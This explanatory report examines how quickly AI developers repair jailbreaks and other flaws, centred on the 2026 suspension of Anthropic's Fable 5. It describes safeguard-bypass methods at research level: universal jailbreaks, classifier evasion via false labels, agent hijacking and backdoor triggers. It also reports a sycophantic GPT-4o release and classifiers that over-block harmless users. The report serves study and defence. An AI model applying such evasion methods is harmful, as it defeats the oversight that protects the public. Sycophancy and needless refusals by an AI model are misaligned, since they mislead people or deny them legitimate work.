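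The two sides' accounts of Friday 12 June don't quite match. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an administration official says staff spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic describes a call at 1 pm Eastern time that gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 but no details of the threat. According to Herrera and Nolan, officials would also have accepted a fix. Anthropic neither took the models down nor provided a fix in time. The export-control order reached the company at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, and users had lost access by about 10 pm.

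Amazon also had to switch off the models on its own platform, after Anthropic asked it to revoke access to both for all users in all regions. Pingoru's *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026), a copy of Amazon's public status notice, gives the time as 01:26 UTC on 13 June (9:26 pm on Friday in Washington), four hours and five minutes after the order. That may not be the exact minute when the last customer lost access, but it is consistent with reports of a shutdown by 10 pm and suggests that going through a cloud partner added little or no delay.

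The technical work probably took only part of those four hours. Axios reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his colleagues were still arguing their case after they learned the order was coming. A company that had already decided to withdraw a model could presumably do it faster.

### Eighteen days of repair and negotiation

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. In the meantime, the company trained the new classifier, which blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic hasn't published when the classifier was ready, so 18 days is an upper limit on how long the engineering took after the order.

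Talks with the government filled nearly the whole suspension, lasting roughly two and a half weeks according to S&P Global. Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but by Tuesday the two sides had reached an impasse. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many security experts say that no developer knows how to build these, so a new classifier would not have met the demand however quickly Anthropic had trained it. By Thursday 18 June, Politico was reporting that a deal was in the works that would include a joint method for judging future jailbreaks.

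The government let Mythos 5 return first. On 26 June it approved access for a group of US organisations, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic that the talks had produced "significant progress", according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the group at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, so its early return can't have depended mainly on a better filter. The government was also deciding whom to trust with the model.

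When Fable 5 came back, Anthropic promised to give officials early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, tell them about significant jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Training a classifier doesn't require any of this, so the length of the repair depended on negotiation as well as engineering. The published record doesn't show how much of the 18 days each took.

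Customers on Amazon's cloud got Fable 5 back at about the same time as Anthropic's own customers, though some ways of reaching it failed. Classmethod, a Japanese company that resells Claude, sent the model a test message through Bedrock at 15:50 Japan time on 1 July (2:50 am in Washington) and got an answer. Its *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) records that the model worked when Amazon routed the request within the United States. Worldwide routing produced errors, and another of Amazon's interfaces didn't recognise the model. Amazon now listed Fable 5 in five regions, up from two before the suspension.

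### When a shutdown is worth it

A developer that suspends a model while repairing it protects people from the flaw but takes the model away from everyone. Suppose the repair takes R days, each day with the flaw open does harm h, and each day without the model costs its users v. Keeping the model running until the repair is ready costs hR. Switching it off after s days costs hs for the period before the shutdown and v(R − s) for the period after it. The shutdown is the better choice if

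$$hs + v(R-s) < hR, \quad\text{which simplifies to}\quad v < h$$

A longer repair makes a wrong decision worse but doesn't change which decision is right. That depends on how h compares with v, and both depend on which other models are available. Fable 5's customers could still use Claude Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model, so v was only the extra value Fable 5 gave them. Attackers could use other models too, so h was only the extra harm that the bypass of Fable 5 made possible.

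The two sides disagreed mainly about h. Administration officials said the bypass unlocked dangerous hacking abilities. One told Axios that they did not regard other companies' models as national security threats because none surpassed Mythos's level. On this view, any hole in the safeguards around such a capable model is alarming, even if the first people to find it do nothing remarkable with it. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said it could have avoided the order by fixing the flaw or pausing access.

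In response, Anthropic tested other models and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities Fable 5 had identified for Amazon. All eight of the other models it lists, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the exploit Fable 5 had written. Anthropic also objected to the government's standard, arguing that every model on the market has narrow jailbreaks of this kind, so withdrawing a model for each one would stop companies from releasing new models.

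Outside experts mostly took Anthropic's side. Anthropic had asked Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and once worked on security at Microsoft, to review Amazon's report. She concluded that the researchers had made requests that ordinary defenders make every day. About 100 security professionals, including employees of Google and Nvidia, signed an open letter calling on the government to withdraw the controls. They wrote that models like Mythos are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good".

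Anthropic's evidence about what Amazon demonstrated is convincing because other people could repeat the comparison on models already on sale. Its evidence about how much further a skilled attacker could have gone with the same technique is weaker. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of Mythos's distinctive abilities, and that researchers at CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found both the old and new safeguards extremely strong. The government gave no details of its concern in its letter, and officials have not published any evidence that the bypass led to something worse. On the public evidence, h was small and the shutdown did Fable 5's users more harm than it prevented.

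Moussouris also wrote that the flaw "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. She was too pessimistic about the first point, since the new classifier blocks the technique. Her second point has more support. *Fable's Return and Fallout* records that within days of the model's return, users were complaining of restrictions on coding tasks and basic biology questions.

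### Repairs that left the product running

Developers make most repairs without shutting the model down, and a few of these repairs have published dates. In April 2025, OpenAI replaced the sycophantic version of GPT-4o in about a day because it still had the earlier weights. In other cases, developers have to create a new fix.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company fixed two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent within one business day. CAISI found the flaws in 2025 while testing the product, which operates a computer and visits websites on a user's behalf. Its team at first thought that the product's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but then combined them with an attack that hijacks the agent itself. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer systems available to the agent in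 that session and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, confirms the collaboration in *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) but gives no repair times, so the one-day figure comes from OpenAI alone.

Two security companies have given dates for other flaws in OpenAI's products. Aurascape reported on 4 August 2025 that users could manipulate the temporary computers ChatGPT works on and get round its safeguards. OpenAI confirmed the problem that day and patched it within two weeks. Zenity found a flaw called AgentForger that let an attacker plant a hidden agent with access to a victim's connected accounts. According to SecurityWeek, Zenity disclosed it to OpenAI on 4 June, and OpenAI had fixed it by 8 June.

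*Whisper Leak* (2025) describes an attack in which someone watching encrypted internet traffic can guess what a user is discussing with a chatbot. The researchers notified 28 providers in June 2025 and name four that had fixed the flaw by November.

| Flaw | Developer told | Fix in place | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent | 2025 | 2025 | One business day |
| AgentForger | 4 June | 8 June | 4 days |
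| ChatGPT's temporary computers | 4 August 2025 | By 18 August 2025 | Up to 14 days |
| Fable 5 bypass | By 12 June 2026 | By 30 June 2026 | 18 days from the order |
| Whisper Leak at OpenAI and xAI | June 2025 | August 2025 | About 2 months |
| Whisper Leak at Mistral | June 2025 | September 2025 | About 3 months |
| Whisper Leak at Microsoft | June 2025 | October 2025 | About 4 months |

There is no fix date for the other 24 providers. Some declined to fix the flaw, and several never replied despite repeated messages. *Whisper Leak* is more informative than the faster cases because its researchers chose the companies and reported the failures, whereas OpenAI and its security partners tend to publicise fixes that went well.

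The Fable 5 bypass is also the only clear jailbreak in the table. The others are mainly faults in the software around a model, where an engineer can often find the responsible code and change it. Both government institutes have worked on jailbreaks, but neither has published repair times. While testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) sent the company more than a dozen detailed reports between May and August 2025. Some of the problems required product changes, and others required further training of the classifiers. The two teams met about once a week, and AISI had unusual help, including early versions of the safeguards and accounts exempt from OpenAI's automatic bans. AISI's notice, *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, confirms the arrangement but adds no dates.

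Some jailbreaks also take much more work to fix than others. Anthropic says in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that it patched a weakness that let testers get past its classifiers with false labels. When the testers found a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful conversations, Anthropic restructured its whole system of safeguards, because a narrow patch would have left similar attacks working. A company could truthfully call either response a fix, although the second must have taken much longer.

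Even the slower AI repairs compare well with repairs to ordinary software. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI's effect on the search for software flaws, examined 1,417 cases from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' findings to software companies. The median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. For outside reports about Google's Chrome browser, the median was 36 to 45 days in 2026, and 16 to 26 days for reports that named an AI system as the finder. These figures come from hundreds of routine cases, so a close comparison with a few well-known AI repairs would be unfair. They also leave out the time users take to install a fix, which most users of a hosted model don't have to do.

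The Zero Day Initiative gives companies 120 days to fix a flaw before it may publish it, and the median fix time for each year falls just under that limit. Many companies probably plan their work around the deadline, though they may also need about that long. Nobody has set a comparable deadline for jailbreaks.

### Getting a report to the developer

All these times start when the developer hears about the flaw. An outsider who finds a jailbreak may have trouble getting that far.

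Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, looked for the flaw-reporting policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. They found no public reporting channel at 36% of the companies, and only 18% mentioned flaws specific to AI. Among companies that develop the underlying models, 8% lacked a channel. But many channels exclude jailbreaks. They put the acceptance rate for jailbreaks at 27%, compared with 71% for prompt injection and 90% for model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by studying its answers. Companies seem more willing to accept reports of attacks on their customers or their property than reports of customers misusing the product.

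*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes how developers respond when outsiders report flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper found a universal jailbreak in an xAI model and emailed it to the address the company lists for safety problems. He included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several leading developers, and has personal contacts at others. Even so, he finds that companies dispute how serious a flaw is, choose their own timetable and don't promise to act.

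OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly the only leading developers with a specific route for reporting jailbreaks. Both pay for jailbreaks that get a model to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers have to apply, be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's terms forbid participants to discuss a jailbreak outside the programme without the company's consent, even after it has been resolved.

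Some secrecy is sensible, because a working jailbreak for weapons advice is dangerous until the developer blocks it. Security researchers usually handle this with an embargo of a few months, during which they can still warn other companies privately. An indefinite secrecy agreement removes the pressure that publication puts on a slow developer. It may also prevent a researcher who reports a jailbreak to one company from warning others whose models are vulnerable to it.

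Google, Meta and xAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google's stated reason is that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", so it relies on the feedback buttons inside its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave clicked the thumbs-down button, they received no acknowledgement, and the form for legal complaints carried a warning that Google might not act. Neither had a place to explain how a jailbreak works.

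Google is right that some repairs take a long time, as Anthropic's rebuilt safeguards show, but that is a reason for developers to hear about flaws early. Once a developer knows about a jailbreak, it can add a temporary filter or suspend accounts while it works on a better fix. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AISI have both said that rewards for reporting safeguard bypasses could be useful, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

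Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits also plays a part, since acknowledging a report creates a record that could later help to prove negligence, but they have no direct evidence that this explains xAI's silence. They have stronger evidence that outside pressure changes behaviour. After the government shut down Fable 5, Anthropic opened a programme for hacking-related jailbreaks of that model. It doesn't pay, but anyone can take part without a secrecy agreement, warn other companies, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. The company's programme for weapons-related jailbreaks, where a leak could do more damage, still has the old terms.

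### A scale for severity

A developer that receives hundreds of reports has to decide which to fix first, and the dispute over Fable 5 showed that a company and a government can rate the same jailbreak very differently. In July 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with partners including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It scores a jailbreak on four axes:

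- **Capability gain.** How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond the tools they already have?
- **Breadth.** How many different targets or kinds of attack does it work for?
- **Ease of weaponisation.** How much skill and effort does it take to turn the technique into a working attack?
- **Discoverability.** How easily can an attacker find or obtain the technique?

The four scores add up to a level from CJS-0 (no significant risk) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors may raise the result, for example if the developer has no quick way to block the jailbreak, but they cannot lower it.

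Capability gain matters most because a score of zero on it ends the assessment at CJS-0, regardless of the other three scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software, which became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell just before then would have rated highly because no other tool could find it, but the same jailbreak would rate zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

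This rule would probably rate Amazon's bypass CJS-0 if Anthropic's tests are right. A company in dispute with the government over a jailbreak has helped write a scale that would treat that jailbreak as minor. The rating also depends heavily on who chooses the comparison models and how hard they try to reproduce the attack. A developer has an interest in finding that its rivals' models are just as dangerous, so an outside body would be a better judge.

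Under the rule, an unrepaired jailbreak's score can also fall from high to zero as other models improve. That makes sense for deciding what one company should do next, but a low score doesn't mean the public is safe.

The severity scale for jailbreaks doesn't set repair times. Anthropic promises to begin temporary measures immediately after confirming a jailbreak of the most severe kind, such as one that criminals are using to cripple a power grid. It is also setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock. Anthropic gives no deadline for a full repair or for responding to less severe jailbreaks.

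### Sending one report to many companies

A jailbreak often works on several companies' models, but developers rarely pass reports on to their competitors. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws. Only three accepted anonymous reports. One form had 7 fields and another had 53. Developers told the researchers that they need to know which version of a model was involved and how the user reached it, because the same model may behave differently in a chatbot and in another company's app. Most forms had a field for the model's name but not for these details, so the developer has to find them out before it can start on a fix.

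FLARE-AI, the reporting site they built, is meant to solve both problems. Reporters first say whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Possessing such material can be a crime even for a researcher, so the site directs those cases to the authorities and doesn't accept the files. Other reporters must answer six questions and can answer up to 30. The site then produces a report in a standard format that other organisations' software can read, and the reporter chooses where to send it.

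One place to report a flaw is the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has coordinated repairs of ordinary software flaws since 1988. Its staff review the report and, if they think it warrants action, contact the affected developers and the companies that have built products on their models. The university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that they can also give the flaw a public identification number, so that everyone who uses the affected product can look it up. This could help most when a flaw spreads through partner companies the finder doesn't know about.

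The flaw-reporting system FLARE-AI was still a demonstration when it opened in July 2026. It could deliver reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026). The team had asked security researchers to test early versions by filing flaws they had already found, which exposed confusing terms and missing options. The team has not yet measured whether reports through FLARE-AI lead to faster repairs.

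Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to grade each jailbreak, notify every affected company on the same day under a limited embargo, and publish how long each model's developer takes to fix its flaws. The published times would fill the largest gap in the evidence on hosted models, because the public now has only the dates that companies choose to release.

### Deadlines for reporting, but not for repair

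Two US states have set deadlines for AI developers, for reporting safety incidents to the authorities but not for fixing the cause. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and allows 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

The deadlines also don't cover most of the flaws that researchers report. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires a death, an injury or actual harm from a catastrophic risk. A researcher's report of a dangerous jailbreak that nobody has yet used would not normally start the 15-day clock, so the developer could leave the jailbreak working for months without missing a deadline under the law.

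## Whether a fix for a jailbreak lasts

A developer can block a reported jailbreak within days and find a reworded version of it working a week later. Fixes to ordinary software fail this way less often. For example, once CrowdStrike's engineers had corrected the mismatch behind the July 2024 crash, that mismatch couldn't crash any more computers.

Developers train a language model on harmful requests paired with refusals, and it then refuses other requests that resemble them. Nobody wrote a rule for which requests it should refuse, so a fix can't work by correcting a mismatch between the model and a rule. A jailbreak disguises a harmful request so that it doesn't resemble the training examples. Developers can add the jailbreak to those examples, but the fix covers only requests the model then treats as similar. If the fix is too narrow, reworded versions of the jailbreak still work, and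 if it is too broad, the model also refuses harmless requests that share a few words with the jailbreak. A good test of a fix checks for both problems and lets attackers study the fix and look for a way round it.

### Retraining a classifier from a few examples

Developers can retrain a small safety classifier much more often than the large model it protects. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed relying on this speed instead of trying to build a perfect defence. Attackers had publicly broken some of the strongest new defences within hours of their release.

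The method starts with one successful example of a new jailbreak. A language model summarises how the example works and writes 1,000 more attempts in the same style, covering many harmful requests. The developer retrains the classifier on these attempts and on harmless chats, then adjusts it to block about as many requests overall as before.

Peng and colleagues tried this with six jailbreak strategies and three models, including GPT-4o. After one example of each strategy, the retrained classifier cut the success rate of further attempts by 99.6%, and that of altered versions it had not seen by 93.6%. Averaged over both tests, 12% of attacks succeeded when the classifier had only the original examples, and 1.3% when it also had the extra ones.

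The altered versions were a fixed set, so nobody was trying to beat the retrained classifier. Peng and colleagues leave testing against attackers who know about the method to future research. They also assume that the developer can spot successful jailbreaks afterwards, which may be harder than fixing them.

A classifier also gets worse over time if the developer doesn't update it. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, trained a detector on one month of jailbreaks and harmless chats from 2023 and tested it on later data. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. They then retrained the detector every week on its own labels, with no further human labelling. At a setting that blocked 0.1% of harmless requests, this cut the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3%.

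Weekly retraining worked because the jailbreaks people shared online changed gradually. If a completely new kind appeared, the detector could label it harmless and then be retrained on that wrong label. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or adapt to it.

In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested rapid retraining in a commercial product. Some of them work for Sangfor, the Chinese company that sells it. Sangfor's staff confirm each new threat and supply at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless, and the system keeps mainly those that the current classifier gets wrong or is unsure about. It retrains the classifier on these and everything it kept from earlier rounds. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about 2 hours of human work, compared with 40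 to 90 hours by hand. Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without staff having to take over.

Ming and colleagues tracked six of these threats, using a score from 0 to 100 that falls when the classifier misses harmful requests or blocks harmless ones. On one threat the score rose from 22 to 99. After the sixth update the classifier still scored at least 96 on all six threats, so the later updates had not undone the earlier ones. It also scored between 92 and 97 on three sets of attacks that other researchers had devised and Sangfor had not used in training. But the system handles only single requests and single exchanges, and the tests did not include attackers who adapted to an update.

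*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) uses a lighter method, in which a detector flags unusual-looking requests and the classifier then receives a small update. It needed only two rounds of updates to block simple template-based jailbreaks, but more for complicated ones. When Ming and colleagues tested it on ordinary-language requests about two harmful subjects, the detector flagged none of them, so it triggered no update. The classifier scored 19 out of 100 on one of the subjects.

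### Changing the model itself

A developer can also train the model further on the reported prompt paired with a refusal. *Patcher* warns that this may fix only the reported failure, not its underlying cause.

*Patcher*'s method repairs models in which an attacker has planted a hidden trigger. It finds the words in the reported prompt that most affected the chance of the unsafe answer. It then trains the model to refuse harmful requests both with and without those words, while keeping its behaviour on harmless requests close to what it was. *Patcher* reports that the repair also withstood attacks designed to evade it. But planted triggers are unusually well suited to repair because particular words cause the failure. The result may not carry over to ordinary jailbreaks, which don't depend on a planted phrase.

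Another approach leaves the model's weights unchanged and places a small add-on before every request. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) make the add-on from a sequence of 50 artificial "words", each a list of numbers. Training adjusts the numbers until the model's answers resemble those of a safer model. For a version of Meta's Llama 2, the add-on takes up 4.7 megabytes, compared with 13 gigabytes for a replacement model. Training the add-on took about 1.7 hours of processor time instead of roughly 96.

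Arif and colleagues tested the add-on on three small models that they had deliberately made too compliant. These models gave unsafe answers to between 68% and 70% of 320 harmful requests. The add-on reduced this to 0%, while a plain written instruction to be safe reduced it only to between 28% and 57%. Three automated jailbreaking methods that had always succeeded failed every time against the patched models. However, the attacks were limited (one had only five tries per request), and Arif and colleagues say that stronger adaptive attacks remain an open question. They measured unsafe answers and fluency in this experiment, but not how many harmless requests the patched models refused.

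One fix can also weaken another. Arif and colleagues trained an add-on to reduce toxic language, which cut the share of test prompts that produced any toxic answers from 100% to 43%. When they then trained the same add-on to reduce gender bias, the toxic share rose to 58%, even though half of the new training examples still targeted toxicity. The share was higher, at 83%, when they kept the first add-on and trained a second to work alongside it. Averaging two separately trained add-ons brought it back to 100%.

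Researchers can also patch a model by changing its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it processes a request. Some patterns of activations are associated with refusing, and a patch can push the activations towards those patterns each time the model runs. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of doing this on four small open models. It started with 50 prompts per model that had produced harmful answers. For each one, it tested the original, 19 harmful variants and 10 harmless prompts with similar wording or structure.

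Before patching, the models refused 18–40% of the harmful prompts and answered 97–99% of the harmless ones. Afterwards they refused 58–96% of the harmful prompts but answered 28–96% of the harmless ones. The 28% figure came from one method on Google's Gemma model. With another method, the same model refused just as many harmful prompts and still answered 87% of the harmless ones.

A general test can miss the damage a patch does. One patch lowered a Llama model's score on a standard knowledge exam by only 0.07 percentage points, but the share of similar harmless prompts the model answered fell by 26 points. Canesse and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to a patch, so even the better results show protection only against variants that a language model had written in advance.

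### The safety margin

A classifier scores how dangerous each request looks, and the developer chooses a threshold above which requests are blocked. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests.

Anthropic calls the extra requests that it blocks as a precaution a "safety margin". It sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups:

- **Prohibited use**, such as writing ransomware.
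- **High-risk dual use**, such as breaking into a client's network to test its defences.
- **Low-risk dual use**, such as looking for flaws that other tools can already find.
- **Benign use**, such as repairing a known flaw.

Claude Fable 5's classifiers are meant to stop prohibited and high-risk requests. They let a request through only if it looks very clearly safe, so they also stop a large fraction of low-risk requests and some benign ones. Anthropic made this safety margin wider for Fable 5 than for its earlier models. The wider margin should help a fix last, because an attacker has to disguise a request more thoroughly to make it look safe.

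Lowering the classifier's threshold also blocks more harmless requests, and even a small error rate affects many users. In an invented example, 10 million people each send one request a day, and 1,000 of those requests are harmful. A lower threshold raises the share of harmful requests caught from 95% to 99%, but it also raises the share of harmless requests blocked from 0.1% to 1%.

| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
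|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked | 950 | 990 |
| Harmful requests missed | 50 | 10 |
| Harmless users blocked | 9,999 | 99,990 |
| Harmless share of all blocked requests | 91% | 99% |

Lowering the threshold stops 40 more harmful requests a day and blocks about 90,000 more harmless users, or roughly 2,250 for each extra attack stopped. That could be worthwhile if the attacks might lead to a biological weapon, but not if they would only produce rude jokes. The errors also fall unevenly. A classifier for hacking will mostly wrongly block programmers and security staff, as Hugging Face discovered when it tried to analyse the attack on its servers.

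Piet and colleagues retrained a jailbreak detector every week. Letting it block ten times as many harmless requests, 1% instead of 0.1%, was a poor trade because the share of jailbreaks it missed fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%.

Better training can help a classifier both catch more harmful requests and block fewer harmless ones. Before one of Sangfor's updates, the classifier caught 97% of harmful requests written in a particular style but blocked 67% of harmless requests in that style. After the update, it caught 98% and blocked fewer than 2% of the harmless ones. So a developer that closes a jailbreak by lowering the threshold for blocking may be able to raise the threshold again once a better classifier is ready. If it never does, each fix can add to the number of harmless requests blocked. Canesse and colleagues identify this build-up across many patches as a problem for future research.

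### How much harder models have become to break

Pessimists and optimists about patching both expect attackers to find new jailbreaks after each fix. Pessimists think patching therefore only replaces one jailbreak with another, while optimists think repeated fixes can make new ones hard enough to find that many attackers give up.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert needed 10 minutes to get the first system to answer a wide range of forbidden biology questions, using a jailbreak that was already public. The second system took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. AISI expects a novice would need far longer. But it found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

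AISI credits the progress to extra layers of safeguards and to more work on finding and quickly fixing universal jailbreaks. The comparison can't separate the effects of the two, and it covers one of the most heavily defended subjects. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's testing, Davies says one model took about five hours to break on biological misuse but about 10 minutes on other harmful subjects. Recent models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to five hours to break. Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric" and says the testers devise more sophisticated attacks each time defenders make progress.

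A model's resistance to attack seems to depend more on its company's effort than on how capable the model is. AISI found almost no relationship between a model's score on a difficult science exam and its resistance to attack. FAR.AI also found differences between companies in July 2026, when it estimated what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol resisted jailbreaking.

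A model that withstands one test can still be jailbroken in another. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's testers found a universal jailbreak for cyber misuse in the earlier GPT-5.5. The security vendor Penligent, summarising OpenAI's document on GPT-5.6, writes that AISI found such jailbreaks in every round of testing up to that model's launch, some within hours. AISI's testers had much more access to the system than an ordinary attacker, which may explain why they succeeded and FAR.AI did not.

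Higher costs matter more when the developer also repairs quickly. Suppose an attacker needs A days to find a new jailbreak, and the developer then needs D days to notice and block it. If the attacker starts looking for the next one only when the last one stops working, the share of time with a working jailbreak is

$$\frac{D}{A + D}$$

In an example with invented numbers, an attacker takes one day to find a jailbreak and the developer takes 14 days to block it, so the attacker has a working jailbreak 93% of the time. If finding one takes 40 days instead, the share falls to 26%. If the developer also cuts its repair time to one day, the share falls to about 2%.

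An attacker who keeps several jailbreaks in reserve, or a group that shares them, can avoid these gaps. The measure also matters less for someone who needs only one answer. Similarly, Peng and colleagues expect rapid repair to work best when each failure does little harm and an attacker needs the model for a long time. A criminal who uses a chatbot every day to write scam messages would lose a lot from repeated interruptions, while someone who wants instructions for a weapon might need the jailbreak to work for only one afternoon.

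Hours of expert work may also become a less useful measure of how hard a jailbreak is to find. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Anyone who can build something similar could replace much of the expert's time with computing power.

The optimists have better evidence about hosted models whose developers invest heavily in safeguards for a particular subject. A rise from 10 minutes to seven hours should stop many casual attackers, though experts still get through. The pessimists are closer to the truth about neglected subjects, less careful companies and attackers with plenty of money. None of these figures measures how long an individual fix lasted.

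### Running old attacks on new versions

Software engineers often keep the input that exposed a past fault and rerun it on each new version of a program, a practice called regression testing. AI developers can do the same with jailbreaks. Sangfor's system already sends an update back for more work if the classifier's score on any earlier threat drops by more than five points.

Repeating old attacks would reveal fixes that later training had undone, as the bias training partly undid the earlier fix for toxic language. This is especially important when a developer replaces a model, because corrections to the old weights don't automatically carry over to a separately trained one. Testing reworded versions of the attacks would show whether a fix had covered the general pattern or only the reported prompt. Testing similar but harmless prompts would show how much the fix had reduced the model's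 usefulness to ordinary users.

These tests could also help settle whether fixes only move the problem from one attack to another. AISI's figures of 10 minutes and seven hours come from different systems, and the testers were improving in the meantime. Testers could run the same old attacks on each new version and separately record how long it took to find a new one. If the old attacks stopped working but new ones remained just as easy to find, the fixes would only have moved the problem. If new ones also took longer to find, even for testers who had become more skilled, the defences would have made the system harder to attack.

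Publishing the attacks would help people misuse any model that was still vulnerable. An outside body such as AISI could keep the attacks private and publish only their success rates against each model version, the date of each fix, and the date someone next bypassed it.

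## How cloud platforms and app makers affect the delay

Many people use an AI model through a company that didn't develop it. A bank may use Claude through Amazon's cloud, and a child may talk to one of OpenAI's models inside a teddy bear. If a fix has to pass through such a company, the company could delay it, as phone carriers sometimes delay Android updates while testing them. How likely that is depends mainly on who runs the model.

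### Who runs the model

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells Claude in two ways. Customers of Claude Platform on AWS sign in and pay through AWS, but Anthropic runs the model, while on Bedrock AWS runs it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, new features typically reach that service on the same day as Anthropic's own API, while Bedrock follows its own release schedule. AWS also tells customers that the timing of new features on Bedrock depends on how long AWS takes to integrate them. Both companies are describing features, but a safety fix to the same software would presumably also have to wait for AWS to integrate it.

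Microsoft sells Claude through Foundry, its platform for AI models. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* explains that Anthropic operates the service, on either Microsoft's infrastructure or its own. The most capable models, Fable and Mythos, run only on Anthropic's infrastructure, so if Anthropic finds a jailbreak in Fable 5, it can protect Foundry's customers without Microsoft having to install anything.

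An app maker builds on one of these services and adds its own instructions and filters. Other companies put a model into an app or operating system, where it runs on the user's device. Each arrangement delays different parts of a fix.

| Arrangement | What arrives automatically | What waits for the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Partner passes requests to the developer | New classifiers and bans, and new weights for customers using an alias | Changes to the partner's own accounts and sign-in |
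| Cloud runs the model | Nothing, unless the cloud lets the developer make changes directly | New weights, new classifiers and shutdowns |
| App built on a hosted model | Classifiers and bans that the host applies | The app's instructions, its filters and its choice of model version |
| Model inside an app or device | Nothing | Every change, which the user's device must then install |

Cloud providers can act quickly when they want to. Amazon switched off Fable 5 about four hours after the government's order in June 2026. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* show that Google offered Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, the day Anthropic released it. But companies prepare for a launch and earn money from it, so a same-day launch is weak evidence of how fast a provider would install an unplanned fix.

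### How long old versions last

Many business customers rely on pinned model versions, so cloud platforms keep old versions running for a year or more. A flaw in a version's weights can remain for as long as the platform offers that version.

Microsoft stops changing a model's weights once the model leaves its preview stage, and normally retires the model 18 months after launch. New customers can't start using it after 12 months. Customers with ordinary deployments can set them to upgrade when Microsoft chooses a new default version, when the old version retires, or never. Apps set never to upgrade stop working when the old version retires. Customers who have reserved computing capacity always have to switch versions themselves. Claude on Foundry follows Anthropic's retirement dates instead.

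In a post for business customers, Microsoft recommends manual upgrades with "explicit certification" for high-risk or regulated uses, and upgrading when the next default version arrives for low-risk ones. This is sensible advice for a hospital that can't risk a new model misreading its records, but the hospital may get corrected weights months after a company that uses the same model to write advertisements.

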